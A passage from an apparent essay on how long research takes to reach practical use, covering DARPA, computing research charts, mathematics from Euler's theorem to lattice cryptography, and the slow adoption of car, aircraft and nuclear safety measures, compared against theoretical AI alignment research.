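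The effect of the fixed term is harder to assess, because a manager who will leave in four years has reason both to hurry and to choose projects that are nearly finished. Either habit would give DARPA short lags, but only hurrying would bring any technology into use sooner.

### The charts of computing research

A wider set of examples comes from the "tire tracks" chart, named for its appearance, which a board of the National Academies first published in 1995. It has a row of parallel lines for each field of computing. In the 2012 version, a red line marks university research and a blue one industrial research (Computing Research Association, *Tiretracks to Innovation in Information Technology*, 2013). A dotted black line begins with the first viable products, turns green when the market reaches $1 billion a year, and thickens at $10 billion. Hill, a computer scientist who wrote about the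 chart, says personal computers reached $1 billion in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s.

The 2020 report says that the time from basic research to commercial impact "varies widely" and can be decades, and that nobody can easily tell in advance which research will pay off quickly. It doesn't give a typical lag for computing, although people sometimes use the chart to support one.

Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long to Move From Concept to Commercial Success* (2013) attributes the thirty-year figure to the computer scientist Bill Buxton, as the usual time between the first laboratory prototype of a breakthrough and its use everywhere. The computer mouse fits this well. It was invented in 1963, came with a personal computer in 1984, and was used by most people by the early 1990s. Brooks similarly estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory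 demonstration, and that finished software typically takes 20 or more to spread. Both men have long experience in the field, but neither figure is an average over a defined set of results.

The chart is weak evidence about lags. It was meant to correct the belief that the computing industry had succeeded without government research, and people used it in presentations to Congress. A committee picked the examples. Documentation for the developments shown in editions before 2012 was not preserved, so nobody can fully check the older dates. The chart's endpoint, a billion-dollar market, is also a poor measure for alignment, because every large AI company could be using a safety method without that method creating such a market.

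The same products also draw on several lines of research. The National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) traced Google to at least three fields, and the 2020 edition traced it to at least five, so Google has no single lag between research and use.

The 2020 report is more informative about why lags are long. Researchers and funders often give up on an idea when progress slows, then return to it once something else has changed. IBM developed virtual machines in the 1960s so that several people could share one expensive computer. Stanford researchers revived the technique in the 1990s to run several operating systems on one machine, and it later became a foundation of cloud computing. Progress in neural networks, the basis of current AI systems, depended on better algorithms, more data and far more computing power. Brooks dates the first mathematical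 models of neurons to 1943, recognisable ancestors of today's artificial neurons to 1960, and networks good enough to displace other methods of labelling images to 2012.

Formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a computer system behaves as intended, is the example closest to safety research. Computer scientists invented one of its main techniques, model checking, in the early 1980s. Software companies adopted such methods years later, after researchers had made them easier to use and potential users had recognized that they could prevent attacks and losses. Microsoft used them in a tool for checking drivers, the programs that control devices such as printers, and the tool greatly reduced crashes in Windows. Part of the lag before a safety method is used may therefore be the time it takes for people to want it.

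### Old ideas and protected budgets

The lag looks shorter for DARPA's projects if we count from when DARPA got involved. Packet switching was several years old when ARPA started building its network, the theory behind stealth was 12 years old, and the Urban Challenge came 20 years after Brooks saw the car near Munich. If an idea takes 30 years to reach use whoever pays for it, an agency that joins in year 22 can report a lag of eight years without having sped anything up.

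One of DARPA's indirect successes dates back much further, to the Second World War, when engineers developed ways to protect radio signals from jamming. The armed forces later used related methods in satellites. Qualcomm, founded by researchers whom DARPA had funded at universities, turned these methods into a standard for mobile phones in the 1990s, about 50 years after the wartime work.

Testing whether DARPA speeds things up would require comparing ideas of the same age that it did and did not support, including the failures. The histories in this section leave the failures out. James Fisk, president of Bell Labs when Nelson studied it, gave an impression of how many there might be. He thought that of a thousand scientific problems, a hundred or so would be interesting and only one or two truly rewarding. He was describing how hard it is to choose a good problem, so his ratio is not a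 success rate for Bell's projects, which its scientists had already selected.

The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005) likewise concluded that a few very large successes make the spending worthwhile overall. Its committee interviewed about 140 research managers and researchers and found that the emphasis had shifted away from risky exploratory work because managers could more easily justify research for a known need. A funder that makes this shift may well shorten its average lag between discovery and use, but lose some of the large successes that justify the rest of its spending.

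Bell Labs could wait for results because AT&T was a regulated monopoly, with income from telephone users and a guaranteed customer for anything that improved the network. Nelson doubted that a small industrial laboratory could have paid for the transistor project. The 2003 report found that the companies doing the most fundamental research tended to be large and dominant, like AT&T and IBM, and that even these two tied their research more closely to their products once competition increased. Like Bell Labs, AI companies employ both researchers and the people who use their research, but they compete hard with one another. They may therefore be quick to adopt research that is nearly ready but reluctant to fund anything like the years of semiconductor physics that preceded the transistor.

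## From pure mathematics to practical use

The transistor appeared 16 years after the theory that explains it. Some mathematical results went unused in practice for ten times as long, and mathematics is farther from patents than any other field in Ahmadpoor and Jones's citation network. Yet a few mathematical theories were used in products within a decade, and their inventors had usually started from a practical problem. Agent foundations and the theory of debate consist largely of definitions and theorems, so it matters whether they are likely to follow the slow cases or the fast ones.

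### Uses that nobody planned

The standard example of pure mathematics becoming useful is number theory, the study of whole numbers. In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a military use for it, and that it seemed unlikely anyone would for many years. He also judged that his own work had no practical value. Number theory is now used to protect military messages and card payments.

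The result that made this possible was already old when Hardy wrote. Euler (1763) proved in *Demonstration of a new method in the theory of arithmetic* that if M and n have no common factor, then M raised to the power φ(n) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. φ(n) is the number of whole numbers up to n that share no factor with n. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1978) used this theorem in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* to build the encryption method now called RSA.

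Suppose Alice wants people to send her secret messages. She picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get n = 33. Because n is the product of two different primes, φ(n) is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. She then picks two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20, such as 3 and 7. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret. To send her the message 4, Bob calculates 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. Alice calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Euler's theorem guarantees that this works, because raising the message to the power 3 and then 7 is the same as raising it to the power 20 + 1. An eavesdropper who could split n into its primes could work out the secret number, so Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each.

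They found the method in April 1977, 214 years after Euler's paper. Hardy was less wrong than the story usually implies, since he had ruled out a military use only for "many years". Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, described a very similar scheme in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), 33 years after Hardy wrote, but the note stayed secret. The first known military device to use this kind of cryptography was a secure telephone from the 1980s, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

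Curved geometry is another common example. In 1854 Bernhard Riemann described geometry in curved spaces with any number of dimensions. In 1912 Einstein got help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and in 1915 he published general relativity, in which matter curves space and time. This is one of seven histories that Peter Rowlett (2011) collected in *The unplanned impact of mathematics*.

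Relativity is itself a theory, so the usual practical example is satellite navigation. A clock on a GPS satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on one on the ground. Light travels about 11 km in that time, so engineers have to correct for the difference. The first GPS satellite went up in 1978, 124 years after Riemann's lecture. But Einstein worked out how gravity affects clocks in 1907, before he took up Riemann's geometry, so satellite navigation depends on that geometry less than people often claim.

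The connection is weaker still for the CT scanner. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct a function from its totals along every straight line. CT scanning requires solving the same problem, because each X-ray beam measures the total amount of material along one line through the body. Doctors first scanned a patient in 1971, 54 years after Radon's paper. But Allan Cormack solved the problem in the 1960s without knowing of Radon's work, and Godfrey Hounsfield's first scanner used a different method of calculation. The scanner would probably have arrived at about the same time if Radon had never written his paper.

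Boolean algebra is a better case because its eventual user took it from the original work. In 1847 George Boole published an algebra of logic in which every quantity is either 0 or 1. Claude Shannon had studied it at university, and in 1937 he noticed that it also describes electrical switches. Two switches in a row pass current only if both are closed, which corresponds to multiplication, and two side by side pass current if either is closed, which corresponds to Boole's "or". An engineer can then use a rule such as xy + xz = x(y + z) to replace four switches with three. Shannon found this use 90 years after Boole's publication and needed no new algebra for it.

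Rowlett had asked historians of mathematics for little-known cases of unplanned impact, so his collection can't show how often or how fast mathematics becomes useful. It does show that "unplanned" can mean several things, including that the inventor had different uses in mind. William Rowan Hamilton invented quaternions, a four-part kind of number, in 1843 and spent the rest of his life promoting them for mechanics and optics, but physicists preferred vectors. About 150 years after their invention, quaternions became a standard way to rotate objects in computer games.

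### Theory written for a purpose

Public-key cryptography began with a practical problem. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. A group of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 keys if each pair has its own, or about 500 billion keys for a million people. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman set out to remove the need for couriers. They described a system in which everyone publishes one key and keeps another secret, but they had no working example of it.

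Rivest and colleagues found a working public-key encryption scheme within a year of the idea's publication. At GCHQ, James Ellis had proposed the same idea in January 1970, and Cocks found his scheme in November 1973. Two separate groups thus went from the question to an answer in less than four years, using eighteenth-century mathematics. Most of the 214 years between Euler's theorem and its use in encryption passed before anyone posed the problem, and few people had reason to pose it before computers began sending messages.

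Putting the answer to use took longer. In 1978 a high-speed computer needed a few seconds to encrypt a 200-digit message. Rivest's team designed a chip to speed this up, but it never worked properly. In about 1980 the company Racal-Milgo began making equipment with an RSA option for protecting data links. But van Oorschot judges in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* (2020) that the invention had little noticeable effect on society in its first decade. Bankers still distrusted new algorithms in the early 1990s. Widespread use came after March 1995, when the Netscape browser began to encrypt the connection between shoppers and websites.

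How long adoption took depended heavily on who had to agree. Engineers began the first major open standard for secure email in about 1990. Three decades later, van Oorschot saw no widely compatible system in sight, because nobody had found a way for all the world's email users to trust one another's keys. WhatsApp turned on encryption for more than a billion people in April 2016. One company ran the whole service, and its users didn't have to do anything.

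Three later theories also had a purpose from early on, although the lags differ a good deal.

- **Differential privacy** lets an organisation publish statistics without exposing individuals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006. Roughly, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that is about 10.5 per cent. The US Census Bureau used a version in 2008 for a map of where people live and work.
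- **Zero-knowledge proofs** convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985. Simple versions for identifying smart cards came fairly soon, but the digital currency Zcash, which uses the proofs to check payments while hiding who paid whom, started only in 2016.
- **Lattice cryptography** relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai gave it a theoretical basis in 1996. It became urgent because a large quantum computer could break RSA. The US standards institute NIST opened a competition for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, two of them based on lattices.

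| Result | Use counted here | Lag | Did its inventors intend a use of this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem (1763) | RSA in commercial equipment (about 1980) | about 217 years | No |
| Quaternions (1843) | Computer games (1990s) | about 150 years | No |
| Riemann's geometry (1854) | Satellite navigation (1978) | 124 years | No |
| Boolean algebra (1847) | Design of switching circuits (1937) | 90 years | No |
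| Radon's formula (1917) | CT scan of a patient (1971) | 54 years | No |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (1985) | Zcash (2016) | 31 years | Partly |
| Lattice cryptography (1996) | US standards (2024) | 28 years | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography (1976) | RSA in commercial equipment (about 1980) | about 4 years | Yes |
| Differential privacy (2006) | US Census Bureau map (2008) | 2 years | Yes |

Every unplanned use had a longer lag than any planned one, but much of this gap comes from the choice of starting date. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that having a purpose speeds mathematics up. The same RSA equipment appears twice, with a lag of about 217 years from Euler and about 4 from Diffie and Hellman. The lag for lattices would grow from 28 years to 128 if it started in 1896, when Hermann Minkowski published a book on their geometry. A theory written for a purpose has a short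 lag partly because someone has already noticed a use for the older mathematics behind it.

Ellis's work at GCHQ offers a rough comparison. His report contains no sign that he saw how his idea could solve the problem of distributing keys, and no known product came from it. Diffie and Hellman published their version six years later, and it led to an industry. Secrecy could explain this difference just as well as Ellis's failure to state a use, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies could build on his work.

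### Time to prove and time to use

All these lags start once somebody has obtained a result. The time it takes to prove a conjecture comes before that, and people often confuse the two periods. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures, among them the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years to prove, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78. These figures don't measure how long either result took to become useful.

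Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, uses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, both open and settled, to estimate how long it takes to prove one. The fitted half-life is 117 years, so half of conjectures are still open 117 years after being posed, and a quarter are still open after 234. On that curve, mathematicians settle about 11 per cent within 20 years.

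Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied a similar list of 144 conjectures, of which 60 were settled. Their best simple model gave each open conjecture a 1 per cent chance of being settled each year, which implies a half-life of about 69 years and an 18 per cent chance within 20. They warned that the data were too sparse for a firm conclusion and that other curves fitted about as well. The number of mathematicians had also grown enormously over the period.

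Hisano and Sornette's forecast for the P versus NP problem shows how easily such models go wrong. The problem is, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They put the chance of an answer by 2024 at 41 per cent, which is what their model gives for the full 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem (1 − e^(−0.53)). But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. With a constant yearly chance, earlier failures make no difference, so the chance for the remaining 12 years should have been only 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. The problem was still open when 2024 ended.

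Both lists probably make mathematics look slower than it is. A conjecture proved after three years seldom becomes famous enough for Wikipedia, and both studies mention that hard problems are easier to remember. The figures also describe human effort, but AI models have since solved over half of a set of research problems called First Proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

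People sometimes rely on mathematics before the relevant proof exists. In the 1970s the engineer Gordon Lang designed a modem around an especially tight way of packing spheres in eight dimensions, because tightly packed signals carry more data. Mathematicians did not prove that this packing was the tightest possible until 2016. The security of RSA encryption depends on large numbers being hard to split into primes, which nobody has ever proved. People trust RSA because many able mathematicians have tried to break it and failed.

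### Where theoretical alignment belongs

Theoretical alignment has one clear advantage over number theory, in that its researchers already know what they want it for. Nobody has to find a use for it by chance, as Shannon did for Boole's algebra. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to design an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed a research programme that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system will meet the specification if the model is right. If purpose were all that mattered, both would belong in the lower half of the table.

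AI alignment lacks an agreed statement of the problem. Rivest and colleagues could list exactly what an encryption system had to do, starting with the requirement that decoding a coded message returns the original. Anyone could check a proposed system against most of the list, and attack it to test the rest. Soares and colleagues also listed conditions, but they found no proposal that met them all, and researchers still disagree about what the conditions should be. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would have to define harm mathematically.

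This contrast was less sharp in early cryptography. In the original form of RSA, an eavesdropper who knows that a message is either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both words with the published key and see which result matches the encrypted message. RSA equipment was already on sale by the time Goldwasser and Micali gave a definition of security that rules this out, in 1982. Alignment theorists might likewise produce something useful from a partial definition. But cryptographers could learn from each break and repair the system, while a developer may not get a second chance if a safety guarantee fails on a very capable AI.

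Differential privacy is probably the closest precedent. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one couldn't learn without it. Dwork later showed that no useful database could meet that standard. A workable definition came 29 years after Dalenius's and was first used two years later. Agent foundations seems to be still waiting for its workable definition, so a forecast that used only the two-year lag would leave out the longer wait.

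Another difficulty is that a theorem about an ideal reasoner applies to a language model only as far as the model resembles one, whereas Euler's theorem holds exactly for the numbers inside a computer. Both difficulties are smaller for narrow systems. Power grid engineers already have numerical limits for voltage and frequency, and decent models of how the grid behaves, so a proof that an AI controller stays within those limits could follow cryptography's timetable. A general-purpose assistant has no such list of limits, and somebody would have to write one before anyone could prove that the assistant stays within it.

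## From safety research to adoption in cars, aircraft and nuclear power

Model checking went largely unused for years until software companies saw a reason to use it. Safety equipment often spreads slowly too, because the buyer may get little in return. A driver who buys better brakes never learns which crash they prevented, and part of the benefit goes to pedestrians and other drivers who didn't pay for them. A safety device can therefore work well for years while few people install it, until a government requires it or an accident changes people's minds.

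The lag for safety devices has three stages. Invention lasts from the early research until someone puts a working device into service. The wait for a mandate lasts until the law requires the device on new equipment. Replacement lasts until most of the old equipment without the device is out of use. The last two stages make up most of the adoption lag, and more research does little to shorten them.

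### Seat belts and airbags

Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven patented a three-point seat belt in 1951, according to Consumer Reports' *Anatomy of the modern seat belt*. Volvo first sold cars with such a belt in 1959, using a design by its engineer Nils Bohlin. By 1963 all Volvo's cars had front belts, and the company let other carmakers use the design free, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents and claimed that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by up to 75 per cent. The study helped persuade the American government to require belts in new cars from 1968, 17 years after the patent.

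Bohlin worked for the company selling the belt, and people who chose to wear one may have been more careful drivers. But the American car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later estimated that three-point belts reduce a driver's risk of death by 42 per cent in frontal crashes between vehicles.

Seat belts protect only people who wear them, and in the early 1980s about one in seven Americans did. In 1984, 16 years after the mandate to install belts, states began passing laws that required people to wear them. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane estimated that all car safety technologies together saved 4,835 lives that year and about 11,300 in 1988, and attributed the increase to these laws. Most cars already had belts. By 2012, 86 per cent of people wore them, and belts accounted for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives that safety technologies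 saved that year.

Airbags took longer to become compulsory. John Hetrick patented one in 1953, and General Motors put them in a limited number of cars in the mid-1970s. Driver airbags have been on sale continuously since the 1984 model year, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012).

Much of the delay was political. In 1977 the American government ordered carmakers to install airbags or other protection that worked without any action by the occupant. It withdrew the order in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified doing so. The government issued a new order in 1984, and offered to drop it if states with two thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts. This gave carmakers a reason to campaign for belt laws. Carmakers could also satisfy the order with belts that fastened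 themselves, and a specific requirement for airbags only began to take effect in 1996.

Some caution about airbags was justified, because the early ones inflated with enough force to kill children and small adults. By 2008, investigators had attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Carmakers introduced gentler airbags in the late 1990s, followed by versions that switch off or inflate more softly for a small passenger. Kahane estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,930 lives in 2012 alone, so keeping them off the market would have led to far more deaths than their excessive force did. Testing them earlier with smaller dummies would have been a better precaution.

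### Waiting for old cars to disappear

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. Engineers at Bosch and Mercedes-Benz developed it from the late 1980s, it went on sale in the 1995 model year, and the United States has required it on new light vehicles since September 2011.

Part of that 16-year wait was for evidence. NHTSA measures a device's effect by comparing the crashes of cars built just before and just after a model received it. In 2004, when the agency added up the lives saved by safety technologies, it had to leave out stability control because cars equipped with it had not yet been in enough crashes. A regulator that relies on this kind of evidence can't act until early buyers have driven cars with the device for long enough to produce it.

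Early safety research found no benefit from antilock brakes, and NHTSA never required them, yet by 2010 they were standard or optional on 88 per cent of registered vehicles. Stability control, an extension of the same technology with much better early results, was standard or optional on only 27 per cent. How quickly a safety device spreads is therefore a poor guide to how much good it does.

Requiring a feature in new cars does not add it to the older cars already on the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, estimates how long a feature takes to spread by matching a list of the models that offer it against the number of each model still registered. It then fits a curve and projects it forward. The projection usually stops at 95 per cent of vehicles, because replacing the last few per cent that lack the feature takes many more years and may never finish,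 as some people keep old cars as collectables.

New features usually appear first on luxury cars, which sell in small numbers. In 2004, 37 per cent of new model lines offered stability control, but only 7 per cent of registered vehicles were models that offered it. The share of registered vehicles had reached 80 per cent by 2023, and the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) projects that it will reach 95 per cent in 2034, 39 years after stability control was first sold and 23 years after it became mandatory.

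The institute's 2012 bulletin also gives an estimate for replacement alone. If every new car from the 2013 model year onwards had come with forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely crash, 95 per cent of vehicles would have had the feature in 2034. Even with the invention finished and every carmaker using it, drivers would have needed another 21 years to replace their cars. (New cars are driven more than old ones, so the share of journeys with the feature would have risen somewhat sooner.)

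People have also been replacing old cars more slowly. In 2012 the institute assumed that people would keep scrapping cars at the same rate as before, and expected stability control to reach 95 per cent of vehicles in 2029. It now expects that to happen in 2034. The average American passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, about 10 per cent older than a decade ago, according to the National Safety Council. Longer-lasting cars probably explain much of the five-year delay.

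### Emergency braking and its moving deadline

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Engineers were experimenting with radar-controlled brakes in the 1970s, but the feature didn't reach American buyers until the 2006 model year. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put it on nearly all their new American vehicles by 2022. By the end of 2023 all 20 had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. So the promise put some version of the feature on almost every new car before any law required it. But the Highway Loss Data Institute estimates that only 28 per cent of registered vehicles had it in 2023, and doesn't expect the share to reach 95 per cent until 2045.

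Published crash ratings may also speed up adoption, because they let buyers see what they are paying for. *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), from IIHS, the insurers' institute that runs many of the ratings, reported that the share of tested vehicles with a good rating had risen by an average of 2 percentage points a year on a crash test introduced in 1995, and by 6 points a year on one introduced in 2012. A senior researcher at IIHS attributed the difference to the growing value of ratings in marketing. Better engineering could also have contributed, and the comparison can't separate the two.

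Congress ordered NHTSA in 2021 to set a minimum standard for emergency braking, and the agency issued it in May 2024. The standard requires more than most existing systems can do. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Most manufacturers have until September 1, 2029 to comply, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

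Supporters of the rule thought it allowed too much time. The NTSB (2023), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, said it had called for compulsory emergency braking for decades and that the proposed deadlines were much too long. After the final rule came out, the president of IIHS called the delay unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024). In January 2025, carmakers sued to block the rule, arguing that it was practically impossible to meet with available technology.

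On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 1, 2031. Its tests of 2025 models had found that the systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency makes the extension final.

The agency had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Once nearly every car on the road complies, each model year's cars would also save roughly that many lives before they are scrapped. A two-year delay would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths, spread over many years, if carmakers could have met the original date but waited for the new one.

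Braking for no reason can also cause a crash. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report for the trucking trade, describes a federal investigation that began in 2023 after 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks braking with nothing in the way. Some trucks stopped completely in a lane of traffic. Truckers have also blamed shadows from overpasses for false braking. These complaints are a good reason to test a stricter system for false alarms before requiring it in every car, although 18 complaints don't give a failure rate and trucks behave differently from cars.

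### Warning systems in aircraft

Airline crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside because they don't know how close the ground is. In the late 1960s the engineer Donald Bateman developed a ground-proximity warning system to prevent this. It used a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, and sounded an alarm if that height shrank too fast.

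On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. By the end of the month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered American airlines to install ground proximity warning systems on their large aircraft within about a year. The FAA could act this quickly because the device already existed.

The early system gave so many false alarms that some pilots learned to distrust it. It also measured only the height above the ground directly below, so crews approaching a steep mountain could get very little warning. In December 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the alarm began, and 159 people died. Bateman's team was already working on a version that compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. The FAA required systems of this kind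 in 2000, and airlines had until 2005 to install them in existing aircraft.

Collision avoidance took far longer, although the accident that prompted it was just as shocking. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956, killing 128 people. Within about two years, Congress had created a new aviation agency, which became the FAA, and the government was spending heavily on radar for air traffic control. But nobody had a device that could warn pilots about other aircraft and tell both crews how to avoid a collision.

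John Morrell of the Bendix company contributed one of the main ideas. He argued that a warning should depend on the time left before two aircraft meet, not on the distance between them:

τ = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so at 8 miles apart they are 30 seconds from colliding. If one jet is instead overtaking the other and flying only 60 knots faster, closing the same distance takes 8 minutes. An alarm set to go off at 8 miles would be urgent for the first pair but a nuisance for the second.

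By the early 1970s, several manufacturers had built collision-avoidance devices that performed well in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that the devices would give too many unnecessary alarms around busy airports. They were probably right to be cautious, since a false alarm could make a pilot climb or dive into the path of a third aircraft. The FAA later turned to a design that used the transponders many aircraft already carried to identify themselves to radar.

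A midair collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978 and made research on collision avoidance more urgent. Another over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killed 82 in 1986, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring large airliners to carry the system the research had produced, known as TCAS. After an extension, airlines had until the end of 1993 to install it. Research and testing had taken about 30 years, and the mandate and installation took about 7.

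Pilots still had to know when to follow the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. In 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. The airliner's TCAS had signalled its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instructions.

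### Nuclear reactors

Some safety research produces a method for finding dangers rather than a device. Probabilistic risk assessment lists the events that could start an accident in a reactor, traces what happens if each safety system works or fails, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose a certain kind of leak occurs once in 100 years of operation, and the main and backup pumps each fail independently one time in 100. The chance of a leak followed by the loss of both pumps is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million per year.

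This assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one tenth of the main pump's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as a flood, the backup fails about 11 per cent of the times it is needed (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). The risk is then about 11 times as high.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that small leaks and human mistakes mattered more than the huge pipe breaks regulators had focused on. A review in 1978 supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

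Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident was similar to the kind the study had warned about, and official inquiries recommended using the study's method more. In 1988 the commission asked every plant to search systematically for its own weak points. The commission's 1995 policy statement called for wider use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed.

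The commission had good reason to distrust the single figure of one in 20,000, but less reason to neglect the study's ranking of dangers, which didn't depend on that figure being right. During those 20 years, engineers and regulators had to learn the method, gather data on failures and agree on how much weight to give the results, though they didn't have to wait for a fleet of old machines to wear out.

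New reactor designs face a different obstacle, finding someone to build them. In the mid-1980s Westinghouse began designing the AP600, a reactor with passive cooling. In an accident, water would flow into the reactor by gravity and circulate naturally as it warmed, cooling the core for three days without pumps or outside power. The commission certified the design in 1999, but no utility ordered it. Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000 to make the electricity cheaper, and the commission certified that design in 2006. China opened an AP1000 in 2018. The first American one, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation in July 2023, nearly 40 years after work on the AP600 began.

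Passive systems can still fail. Some older reactors, including one at Fukushima in Japan, had condensers that could remove heat without pumps. When the March 2011 tsunami cut power to the Fukushima reactor's controls, valves closed and largely disabled its condensers.

The metal tubes around the fuel at Fukushima reacted with hot steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded. Congress then directed the Department of Energy to develop fuel better able to withstand a loss of cooling, for example by coating the tubes with chromium. Test rods entered a commercial American reactor in 2018, but by 2025 plants had used coated tubes only in test quantities. Researchers have to leave the rods in a reactor for years and then examine them, because a coating that failed in normal use could create a new problem in every reactor that adopted it. Once regulators approve the fuel, operators should be able to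 switch to it quickly, since they replace about a third of a reactor's fuel every 18 to 24 months.

### Comparing the three industries

| Safety measure | Early research or patent | First use | US mandate or policy | Wide use | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt | 1951 | 1959 | 1968 | 86% of people belted in 2012 | Getting people to wear it |
| Frontal airbag | 1953 | Mid-1970s | From 1996 | 95% of vehicles about 2016* | Three stages of roughly 20 years each |
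| Stability control | Late 1980s | 1995 | 2011 | 95% of vehicles in 2034* | Replacement |
| Emergency braking | 1970s | 2006 | 2029 (2031 proposed) | 95% of vehicles in 2045* | Invention, then replacement |
| Ground-proximity warning | Late 1960s | Early 1970s | 1974 | Large US airliners, mid-1970s | Invention |
| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | 1956 | Late 1980s | 1987 law | Large US airliners, 1993 | Invention |
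| Nuclear risk assessment | 1975 | Around 1980 | 1995 policy | 1990s | Acceptance by the regulator |
| Passive cooling (AP600 and AP1000) | Mid-1980s | 2023 in the US | None | Not yet | Finding a buyer and building it |
| Accident-tolerant fuel | After 2011 | 2018, test rods | None | Not yet | Testing |

*Highway Loss Data Institute forecasts; those for airbags and stability control count vehicles on which the feature is standard or optional.

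Adoption took longer than invention for seat belts, airbags and stability control, but invention took longer for both aircraft systems. One important reason is that the FAA could order airlines to add a device to aircraft they already owned. The car mandates applied only to new vehicles, and making millions of drivers install stability control in old cars would have been impractical. Airlines were also few enough for the FAA to check that each had complied, and even fewer AI companies could build dangerous systems.

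Accidents shortened the wait for a mandate mainly when a solution was nearly ready. The crash in Virginia led to a rule within weeks because Bateman's device was already available, whereas the Grand Canyon collision was followed by three decades of research. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants in 2012 to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. Most had done so within about five years because suppliers already sold the equipment. The new fuel, by contrast, still had to be developed and tested.

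## How survivorship and censoring distort measured lags

Nearly every safety measure in the last table went into service. The table has no separate row for the collision-avoidance devices that the FAA turned down in the early 1970s, or for ideas that engineers dropped before building anything. Many of the other lags reported so far also leave out failures, because whoever measured them started with a success and asked how long it had taken. Judging all research by the part that succeeded is called survivorship bias.

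A study that begins with successes can't give the chance of success, because the lags of the successes don't show how many attempts failed. For example, 20 useful results with an average lag of 10 years could have come from 25 attempts or from 2,000.

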